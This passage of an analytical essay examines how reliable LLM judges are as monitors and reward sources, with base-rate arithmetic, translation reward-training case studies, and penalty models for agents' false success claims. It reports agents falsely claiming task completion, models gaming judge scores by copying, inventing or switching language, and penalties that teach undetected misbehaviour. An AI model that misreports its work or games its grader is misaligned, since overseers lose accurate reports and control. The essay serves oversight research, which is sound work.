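In 100 runs at the 10% flag rate, the classifier flags ten, and five of them are false successes. If those five are 72% of all the false successes, there are 5 / 0.72 = 6.9 in total. The judge also flags ten, of which 5.8 are false successes. If those are 13% of all the false successes, there are 5.8 / 0.13 = 44.6 in total.

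So the two methods were tested on very different mixtures of runs. Advani doesn't explain how the table was made, but the figures it implies match two known sets. Of the true and false successes, 7% were false in the full collection (616 of 8,762), compared with about 47.5% in the judges' sample. On that sample, even a perfect judge could catch only 21% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the runs, so the judge's recall of 13% is better than it looks. Its precision of 58% would be much lower in practice.

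The judge's figures imply a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, because 4.2 of its ten flags fell on 55.4 true successes. With the same threshold and a prevalence of 7%, its precision would be

(0.07 × 0.13) / (0.07 × 0.13 + 0.93 × 0.076) = 11%

Flagging runs at random would give 7% precision. At this threshold, the judge would flag only 8% of runs. Lowering the threshold until it flags 10%, as the classifier does, would raise its recall to about 16% and leave its precision near 11%, still far below the classifier's 72% recall and 50% precision.

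But the classifier's figures are probably too high for new tasks. Its three pairs of recall and false-alarm rate imply an AUROC of about 0.91, whereas the same kind of classifier scored 0.825 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If the scores of true and false successes each followed a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.825 would mean a recall of about 45% and a precision of about 31% at the 10% flag rate. That recall would still be nearly three times the judge's, but well short of the four to eight times that Advani reports.

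The classifier's precision would also fall if failures were rarer. Its false-alarm rate at the 10% setting is 5.4%. If 1% of 10,000 runs were false successes, it would catch 72 of the 100 and raise 532 false alarms, for a precision of 12%.

### How common abandonment is

Prevalence varies by use. In Tencent's game translations, fewer than 3% of any model's outputs were off-target. Coding agents misreport their work far more often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Some of these claims concerned technical explanations or the source of a piece of evidence, so the rate of false completion claims was probably lower.

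The agent's failure rate also matters. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on long sequences of programming steps. The agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed and 73% of those they passed. At those rates, 42% of such reports are false if half of all steps fail, but only 7% are false if a tenth fail. A larger share of the same judge's alarms would therefore be false as the agent improved.

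Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93.06%. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both results suggest that a current model with access to the record can do much better than Advani's judges did, although the tasks differ.

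Even so, macro-F1 doesn't show how well the detector would work where false reports are rare. Suppose it classifies 93.5% of each kind of report correctly, which would produce roughly the published score. When 37% of reports are false, 90% of its flags would be correct. When 1% are false, only 13% of the same detector's flags would be correct, and its macro-F1 would fall to about 60%.

Allowing for prevalence can also make a judge look better. In the WMT25 test of catastrophic translations, a judge could flag everything, which gives a recall of 100%, a precision equal to the prevalence π, and therefore an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). The lowest F1 among the judges for a language therefore limits how high the prevalence can be. For Serbian the lowest F1 was 7%, so fewer than 4% of the translations were catastrophic. GPT-4.1's F1 of 74% means it caught at least 59% of them and flagged fewer than 3%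 of the rest. This is good evidence for the optimists, at least for failures visible in the text and with a threshold chosen on the same data.

Operators can't simply read the prevalence off the flag rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's raw pass rate is biased unless the judge is perfect. At a prevalence of 1%, Advani's classifier would flag 6.0% of runs, and if there were no false successes at all it would still flag 5.4%. The standard correction is

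π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

The correction works only if the detection rate (R) and the false-alarm rate (F) are accurate. If F had risen unnoticed from 5.4% to 6%, the corrected estimate of the abandonment rate would be 1.9% instead of 1%.

A judge's error rates can also change with the model being judged. The denominator R − F, called Youden's J, is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, Fiedler measured a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. An operator who switches to a new agent therefore needs to remeasure the judge's error rates.

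*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's error rates on outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. This takes a lot of human labelling when failures are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, people would have to check about 10,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 abandoned tasks, and a recall of 72% measured on those 100 cases would still have a margin of error of about 9 points. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that two thousand runs of a model typically contained no failures of the kind the paper studied. Finding none in two thousand runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 0.15%.

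### What "reliable" has to specify

Anyone who claims that a judge is reliable needs to state its recall, its false-alarm rate, the prevalence, and how much harm each kind of error does. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the better of two judges depends on that harm. Both judges looked for policy violations in the same 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contained one.

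| | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 90% | 75% |

Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because it has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations judged correctly and the share of sound outputs judged correctly. They use this measure because it doesn't depend on prevalence, which suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. But an operator reviewing flags has to weigh missed violations against false alarms. Judge A catches 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If the prevalence fell to 1%, a miss would have to be more than about 36 times as bad, although judge A would still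 have the higher balanced accuracy.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets criteria in advance for monitors that predict whether a model is about to act unethically. It assumes a prevalence of 8% and calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of the unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the models it tested met both requirements. A monitor that caught exactly 75% of the unethical cases could flag at most 2.8% of the harmless ones and still meet the 70% requirement. At a prevalence of 1%, that limit would fall to 0.3%.

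A judge's correlation with human ratings doesn't determine its recall or false-alarm rate. Halving all of its scores leaves the correlation unchanged but can push every output below an operator's threshold. The correlation also doesn't show how many bad outputs the test contained, though it can depend heavily on them. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that a few outlying translation systems often made researchers falsely confident in a metric. They proposed setting a minimum score difference and counting two kinds of error, accepting differences that humans don't confirm and rejecting differences that they do.

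The ranking measure WMT used for individual segments in 2025 has the opposite problem. If one in every 500 outputs were a refusal, a judge that ranked every refusal above a real translation would lose at most about 0.004 points, the gap between first and second place that year.

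## What this means for oversight that relies on model judges

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people can't check case by case, usually with help from other AI systems. Model judges are the simplest method, and developers use them in three ways. In monitoring, the judge reads finished work and flags what looks wrong. In selection, the judge picks which of a model's several outputs to deliver. In training, the judge's score is the reward, and the model is updated to increase it.

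### Why a blind spot costs more in selection and training

Suppose a translation model abandons 1% of its tasks, and the judge has such a severe blind spot that it scores every abandoned output above every real translation. As a monitor, this judge would be useless but would do no harm, since 1% of the delivered outputs would be abandoned with or without it. If the judge instead picks the best of eight outputs, an abandoned one wins whenever the eight include at least one. That happens in

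1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

of cases. With 100 outputs to choose from, it happens in 63%.

Training can repeat the selection many times. In one simple method, the model produces eight outputs for each source, the judge picks the one it rates highest, and the model trains on the chosen outputs before the next round. If the model copied them perfectly, the share of abandoned tasks would rise from 1% to 7.7% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. In real models, the share rises much more slowly.

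Selection can also help the operator. A judge that ranks abandoned outputs last will select one only if all eight are abandoned. When Guerreiro and colleagues used COMET-QE to flag fully detached translations, it missed almost all of them, but using it to choose among alternatives greatly raised the share of correct translations. Selection and training both amplify the judge's preferences, whether they are right or wrong.

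### Translation models trained on a judge's score

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used this eight-output method with QE models as judges. They trained two translation models on two groups of languages, one with plenty of translated text and one with little. With a version of COMET-QE as the judge, the reward rose while quality fell in three of the four combinations of model and language group. Outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language were uncommon at first but could surge late in training.

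One of their examples shows why. The task was to translate a Chinese heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", into English. The judge gave the correct translation 2.84 and a German translation 4.58. It gave its highest score, 5.60, nearly twice that of the correct translation, to an output that translated the heading and then started writing the article, adding five rules of its own such as "Never drink alone."

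He and colleagues then added two narrow checks, which excluded any candidate whose length was out of proportion to the source or whose language was wrong according to a language-identification program. The table shows the worst-affected combination, a dedicated translation model called NLLB-200 working between Ukrainian, English and Czech. Both metrics range from 0 to 100.

| | COMET, average | BLEURT, average | COMET, Czech to Ukrainian | BLEURT, Czech to Ukrainian |
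|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 71.2 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 43.4 |
| Trained on the QE score | 73.6 | 41.4 | 73.8 | 30.1 |
| Trained on the QE score with both checks | 79.3 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 55.1 |

A developer who looked only at COMET scores would have thought the training without checks had worked. BLEURT also misses some failures, including the hotel reviews it scored highly against any reference, but here the drop in its score was justified. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found severe wrong-language errors, which COMET penalises only lightly if the meaning is preserved.

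With the checks, training on the QE score improved translation. Professional translators compared a Llama 2 model's outputs from before and after this training, and rated the later ones at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. This is good evidence for combining a general judge with narrow checks. He and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't identify hallucinations, so a fluent invention of about the right length could still earn a high reward.

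Newer judges have similar weaknesses. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examined the translation judge MetricX-24, run without reference translations on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. The task was to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX-24 gave a Korean translation −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. It gave −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented ending about athletes no longer having to worry about safety. All three penalties are smaller than the 5 points a human rater would deduct for a single major error. When Liu and colleagues trained language models on such scores, the models learned in some language directions to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

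Their repair changed the reward to

r = −25 if the output is in the wrong language, and otherwise r = Q + 20A

where Q is the MetricX score and A measures how well the words of the source and the output match up. A program pairs words with similar meanings. A is the F1 of two shares, the share of output words with a partner and the share of source words with one. If a ten-word source has a twenty-word output, and all ten source words but only ten output words have partners, the shares are 100% and 50%, so A is 0.67. The invented half then costs 6.7 points.

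This repair opened new loopholes. Word matching doesn't check which language the output is in, so Liu and colleagues needed the language check as well. Word matching also rewards copying words from the source, which can produce mixed-language text that the language check doesn't reliably catch, so they added a program to find and mask the foreign parts. With the final version, one model's average score from Gemini 3 Flash, which played no part in the training, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 across more than 1,400 language directions.

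Other developers have also stopped relying on a single score. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when only COMET or COMETKiwi was rewarded, BLEU fell quickly because the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Rewarding the sum of BLEU and COMET stopped this. The paper is not entirely consistent, because the caption to the same training curves states that quality improved in every setting.

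*PEGRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to edit draft translations. The reward combines COMETKiwi with a word- or character-matching metric, but it is zero if the model makes no changes to a draft whose estimated quality is below 0.95. Without this rule, a model could earn the draft's score without editing it.

### Rankings that favour metric-selected translations

Choosing outputs by metric also distorts comparisons between systems. The WMT25 organisers warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. They included two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, partly to reduce this bias. But some participants had already used the same judging method as a reward in training.

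The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show how much the choice of judge can matter. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall and had the best or joint-best score on all three trained metrics. But GPT-4.1 gave it 75.0 out of 100, while giving 84.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came eighth. This pattern could come from tuning for the trained metrics or from judges using different criteria, and the scores alone don't show which.

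WMT used an automatic ranking to decide which systems human raters would assess, typically 18 per language pair. For the rest, the automatic rank became the official result. If the metrics underrated a system, human raters might therefore never get the chance to correct the mistake.

An obvious precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reports selecting translations with COMETKiwi and evaluating them with five other metrics, plus human ratings for English to Japanese. But *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that optimising for one metric also strongly distorts the scores of related metrics. Three of the first study's five evaluation metrics are trained scorers that may share some of COMETKiwi's biases, so the human ratings and the two simpler metrics,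 BLEU and chrF++, are the more independent tests.

### When a false claim of success pays

For agents, a small model shows how a judge's blind spot can reward abandonment. Suppose an agent has failed a task. If it admits the failure, it earns 0. If it claims success, it earns 1 when the judge passes the claim and loses k when the judge catches it. With f as the share of false claims that pass, a false claim earns on average

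f − (1 − f) × k

To discourage false claims, the penalty k must make this negative, which requires k to exceed f / (1 − f). If half of false claims pass, the penalty must be more than 1, the full reward for a success. If 87% pass, it must be more than 6.7. The agent doesn't have to plan any of this, because training makes whichever kind of report gets more reward more common.

If false claims carry no penalty, making one raises a model's expected score whenever there is any chance it will pass. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a parallel argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests penalise a model for admitting uncertainty, so guessing scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score answers that admit uncertainty instead of adding new tests for hallucination.

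A very large penalty isn't a complete solution either, because judges also reject real successes. If the judge rejects a share F of true claims, a true claim earns (1 − F) − F × k on average. Once k exceeds (1 − F) / F, an agent that has done the work would earn more by reporting failure. The penalty therefore has to lie between two limits. The table gives both, calculated from Im's results for judges of airline and retail agents.

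| Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 8.1 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 3.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 | 0.35 |

These limits are rough because they come from 120 runs and the first column covers all failures, whereas false claims alone may pass more often. Even so, a workable penalty exists for every judge in the table, including the weak ones. Such a penalty exists whenever f + F is less than 1, or equivalently, whenever Youden's J is above 0. A judge that is poor at detecting false claims can therefore still discourage them if the developer knows the judge's error rates and sets the penalty accordingly.

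Developers could also reward agents for admitting failure. If an admission earned a instead of 0 and there were no penalty, a false claim would earn less on average than an admission once a exceeded f. But if 87% of false claims pass, an admission would have to earn more than 0.87, so the agent would gain less than 0.13 by succeeding instead. Lowering f is better where possible, for instance by involving a customer who can see whether the phone has a signal.

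Using the judge's confidence that a task is complete as the reward can also favor false claims of success over admissions of failure. In most of the pairs that Advani compared, the judges were surer of failure when the agent admitted it than when it falsely claimed success. For example, a judge might correctly fail every run but give admitted failures a 1% chance of being complete and false claims a 10% chance. The false claims would then earn a reward of 0.10 and the admissions 0.01.

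The gap looks harmless, but a common training method enlarges it. In group relative policy optimization, which Liu and colleagues used for their translation models, a program scores several attempts at the same task and adjusts each reward r to

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose eight attempts all fail, and four claim success while four admit failure. If each false claim scores 0.10 and each admission 0.01, the mean is 0.055 and the standard deviation 0.045, so normalization gives every false claim an advantage of +1 and every admission −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same result. Training on these scores could therefore teach an agent to make false claims, even if the judge's yes-or-no verdicts were all correct. Using those verdicts as the reward would avoid this, because all eight attempts would earn the same reward and none would have an advantage.

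The model also holds f fixed, but an agent in training may learn which claims pass. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) and *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) both describe how penalties from an imperfect monitor can teach a model to misbehave undetected. A penalty based on error rates from before training may therefore be too small by the end of training.

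Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, gave a broader warning in his November 2026 lectures in Toronto. He and Geoffrey Hinton argued that such training pushes a model to get a high score instead of genuinely helping people, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. Field adds that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

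Christiano's main concern is loss of control over far more capable systems, and evidence about whisky headings and refunds has little bearing on that. But in both cases, training improves a score that stands in for the work. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the interviewer summarises his view as follows: fixing such loopholes and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, though no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

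### Judges that share the model's errors

A second judge helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of abandoned tasks. If their misses are independent, only 4% of abandoned tasks get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and if the judges always miss the same tasks, the second adds nothing. A judge may also share weaknesses with the model it grades, because a model may not recognize the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

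In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) found a sign of this in GEMBA-MQM, a metric that runs on GPT-4. It often reported no errors in GPT-4's translations where human raters had marked some. It was still the best of the metrics they tested at identifying error-free translations, with an F1 of 50 to 68% depending on the language pair. Its weakness was precision. On Chinese to English, human raters found no errors in only 37% of the translations it passed as error-free. The errors it missed were mostly ordinary translation errors, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would overlook its own refusal or an answer to the wrong task.

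Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much the mistakes of two models overlap. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, so two models that choose the same wrong answer count as more alike than two that choose different wrong answers.

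Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, and was generally lower for the larger judges.

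Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, better judges could catch more errors overall but increasingly miss the same ones. The researchers acknowledge that their study shows a correlation, not a cause, and measures similarity only on questions with fixed answers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether models abandon the same tasks for the same reasons, but it is plausible in some cases. An instruction in a source text can lead a translation model to follow it instead of translating it, and a judge built on the same model reads the same text, so it may be misled too. Recognizing an empty line, however, requires no knowledge that both models might lack. Even then, a program that tests for empty output is a better second check than another language model, because its errors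 are unrelated to the models' errors.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Checking work is often easier than doing it, which is a general reason for optimism that judges can keep up with the models they grade. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has recently shown promise on tasks that are easier to check than to do.

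Their own experiments also show that an imperfect supervisor can still be useful. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were greater when the two models made different mistakes. However, the larger models learned from a fixed set of labels. A model that trains on a judge's reward keeps producing new outputs, so it has many more chances to find one that the judge overrates.

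Several oversight methods try to make checking easier by having a critique model list specific faults, each of which a person or another model then verifies. This could help detect drift, where a judge's written criticism may be more useful than its score, as the Remedy-R example suggested.

In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If one argues that an agent issued a refund and the other points out that the log contains no refund request, the judge can check that one point instead of searching the whole record. Goel and colleagues describe debate as a more promising form of oversight than the simple grading they studied. Debate would still depend on at least one debater noticing the omission, which is less likely if both tend to miss the same things.

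A judge with tools can gather its own evidence, as the judges that operate a phone do. In the most encouraging recent result, Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, which had both the evidence and a method for using it, outperformed the same model with a simpler prompt. This suggests that a good procedure can improve a judge without a better model.

Many kinds of abandonment fit the argument that checking a task is easier than doing it. Recognising a refusal, or a text in Korean instead of Chinese, takes far less skill than translating. Looking up a refund in a database is easier than handling the customer's request. Drift takes more effort to detect because the judge must compare the whole output with the source, but that is still less work than translating it.

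The argument is weaker for claims about work that leaves no product to inspect. Unlike a completed sudoku, which can be checked on its own, an agent's statement that it read 400 files and found no further defects contains almost nothing a judge could use to check it. A log of opened files can show that the agent skipped some files, as it did in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, but it can't show that the agent read the others carefully. To confirm that no defects remain, the judge would have to repeat the original task by reviewing the files again.

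Developers can make some of these cases easier to detect by changing the assignment. They could require an agent to supply the refund's transaction number, or a finding for every file it reviewed, before it reports success. A program could look up the transaction number, and a judge could compare a random sample of the findings with the files. An agent that skipped the work would then have to invent evidence, which would give the judge specific claims to check.
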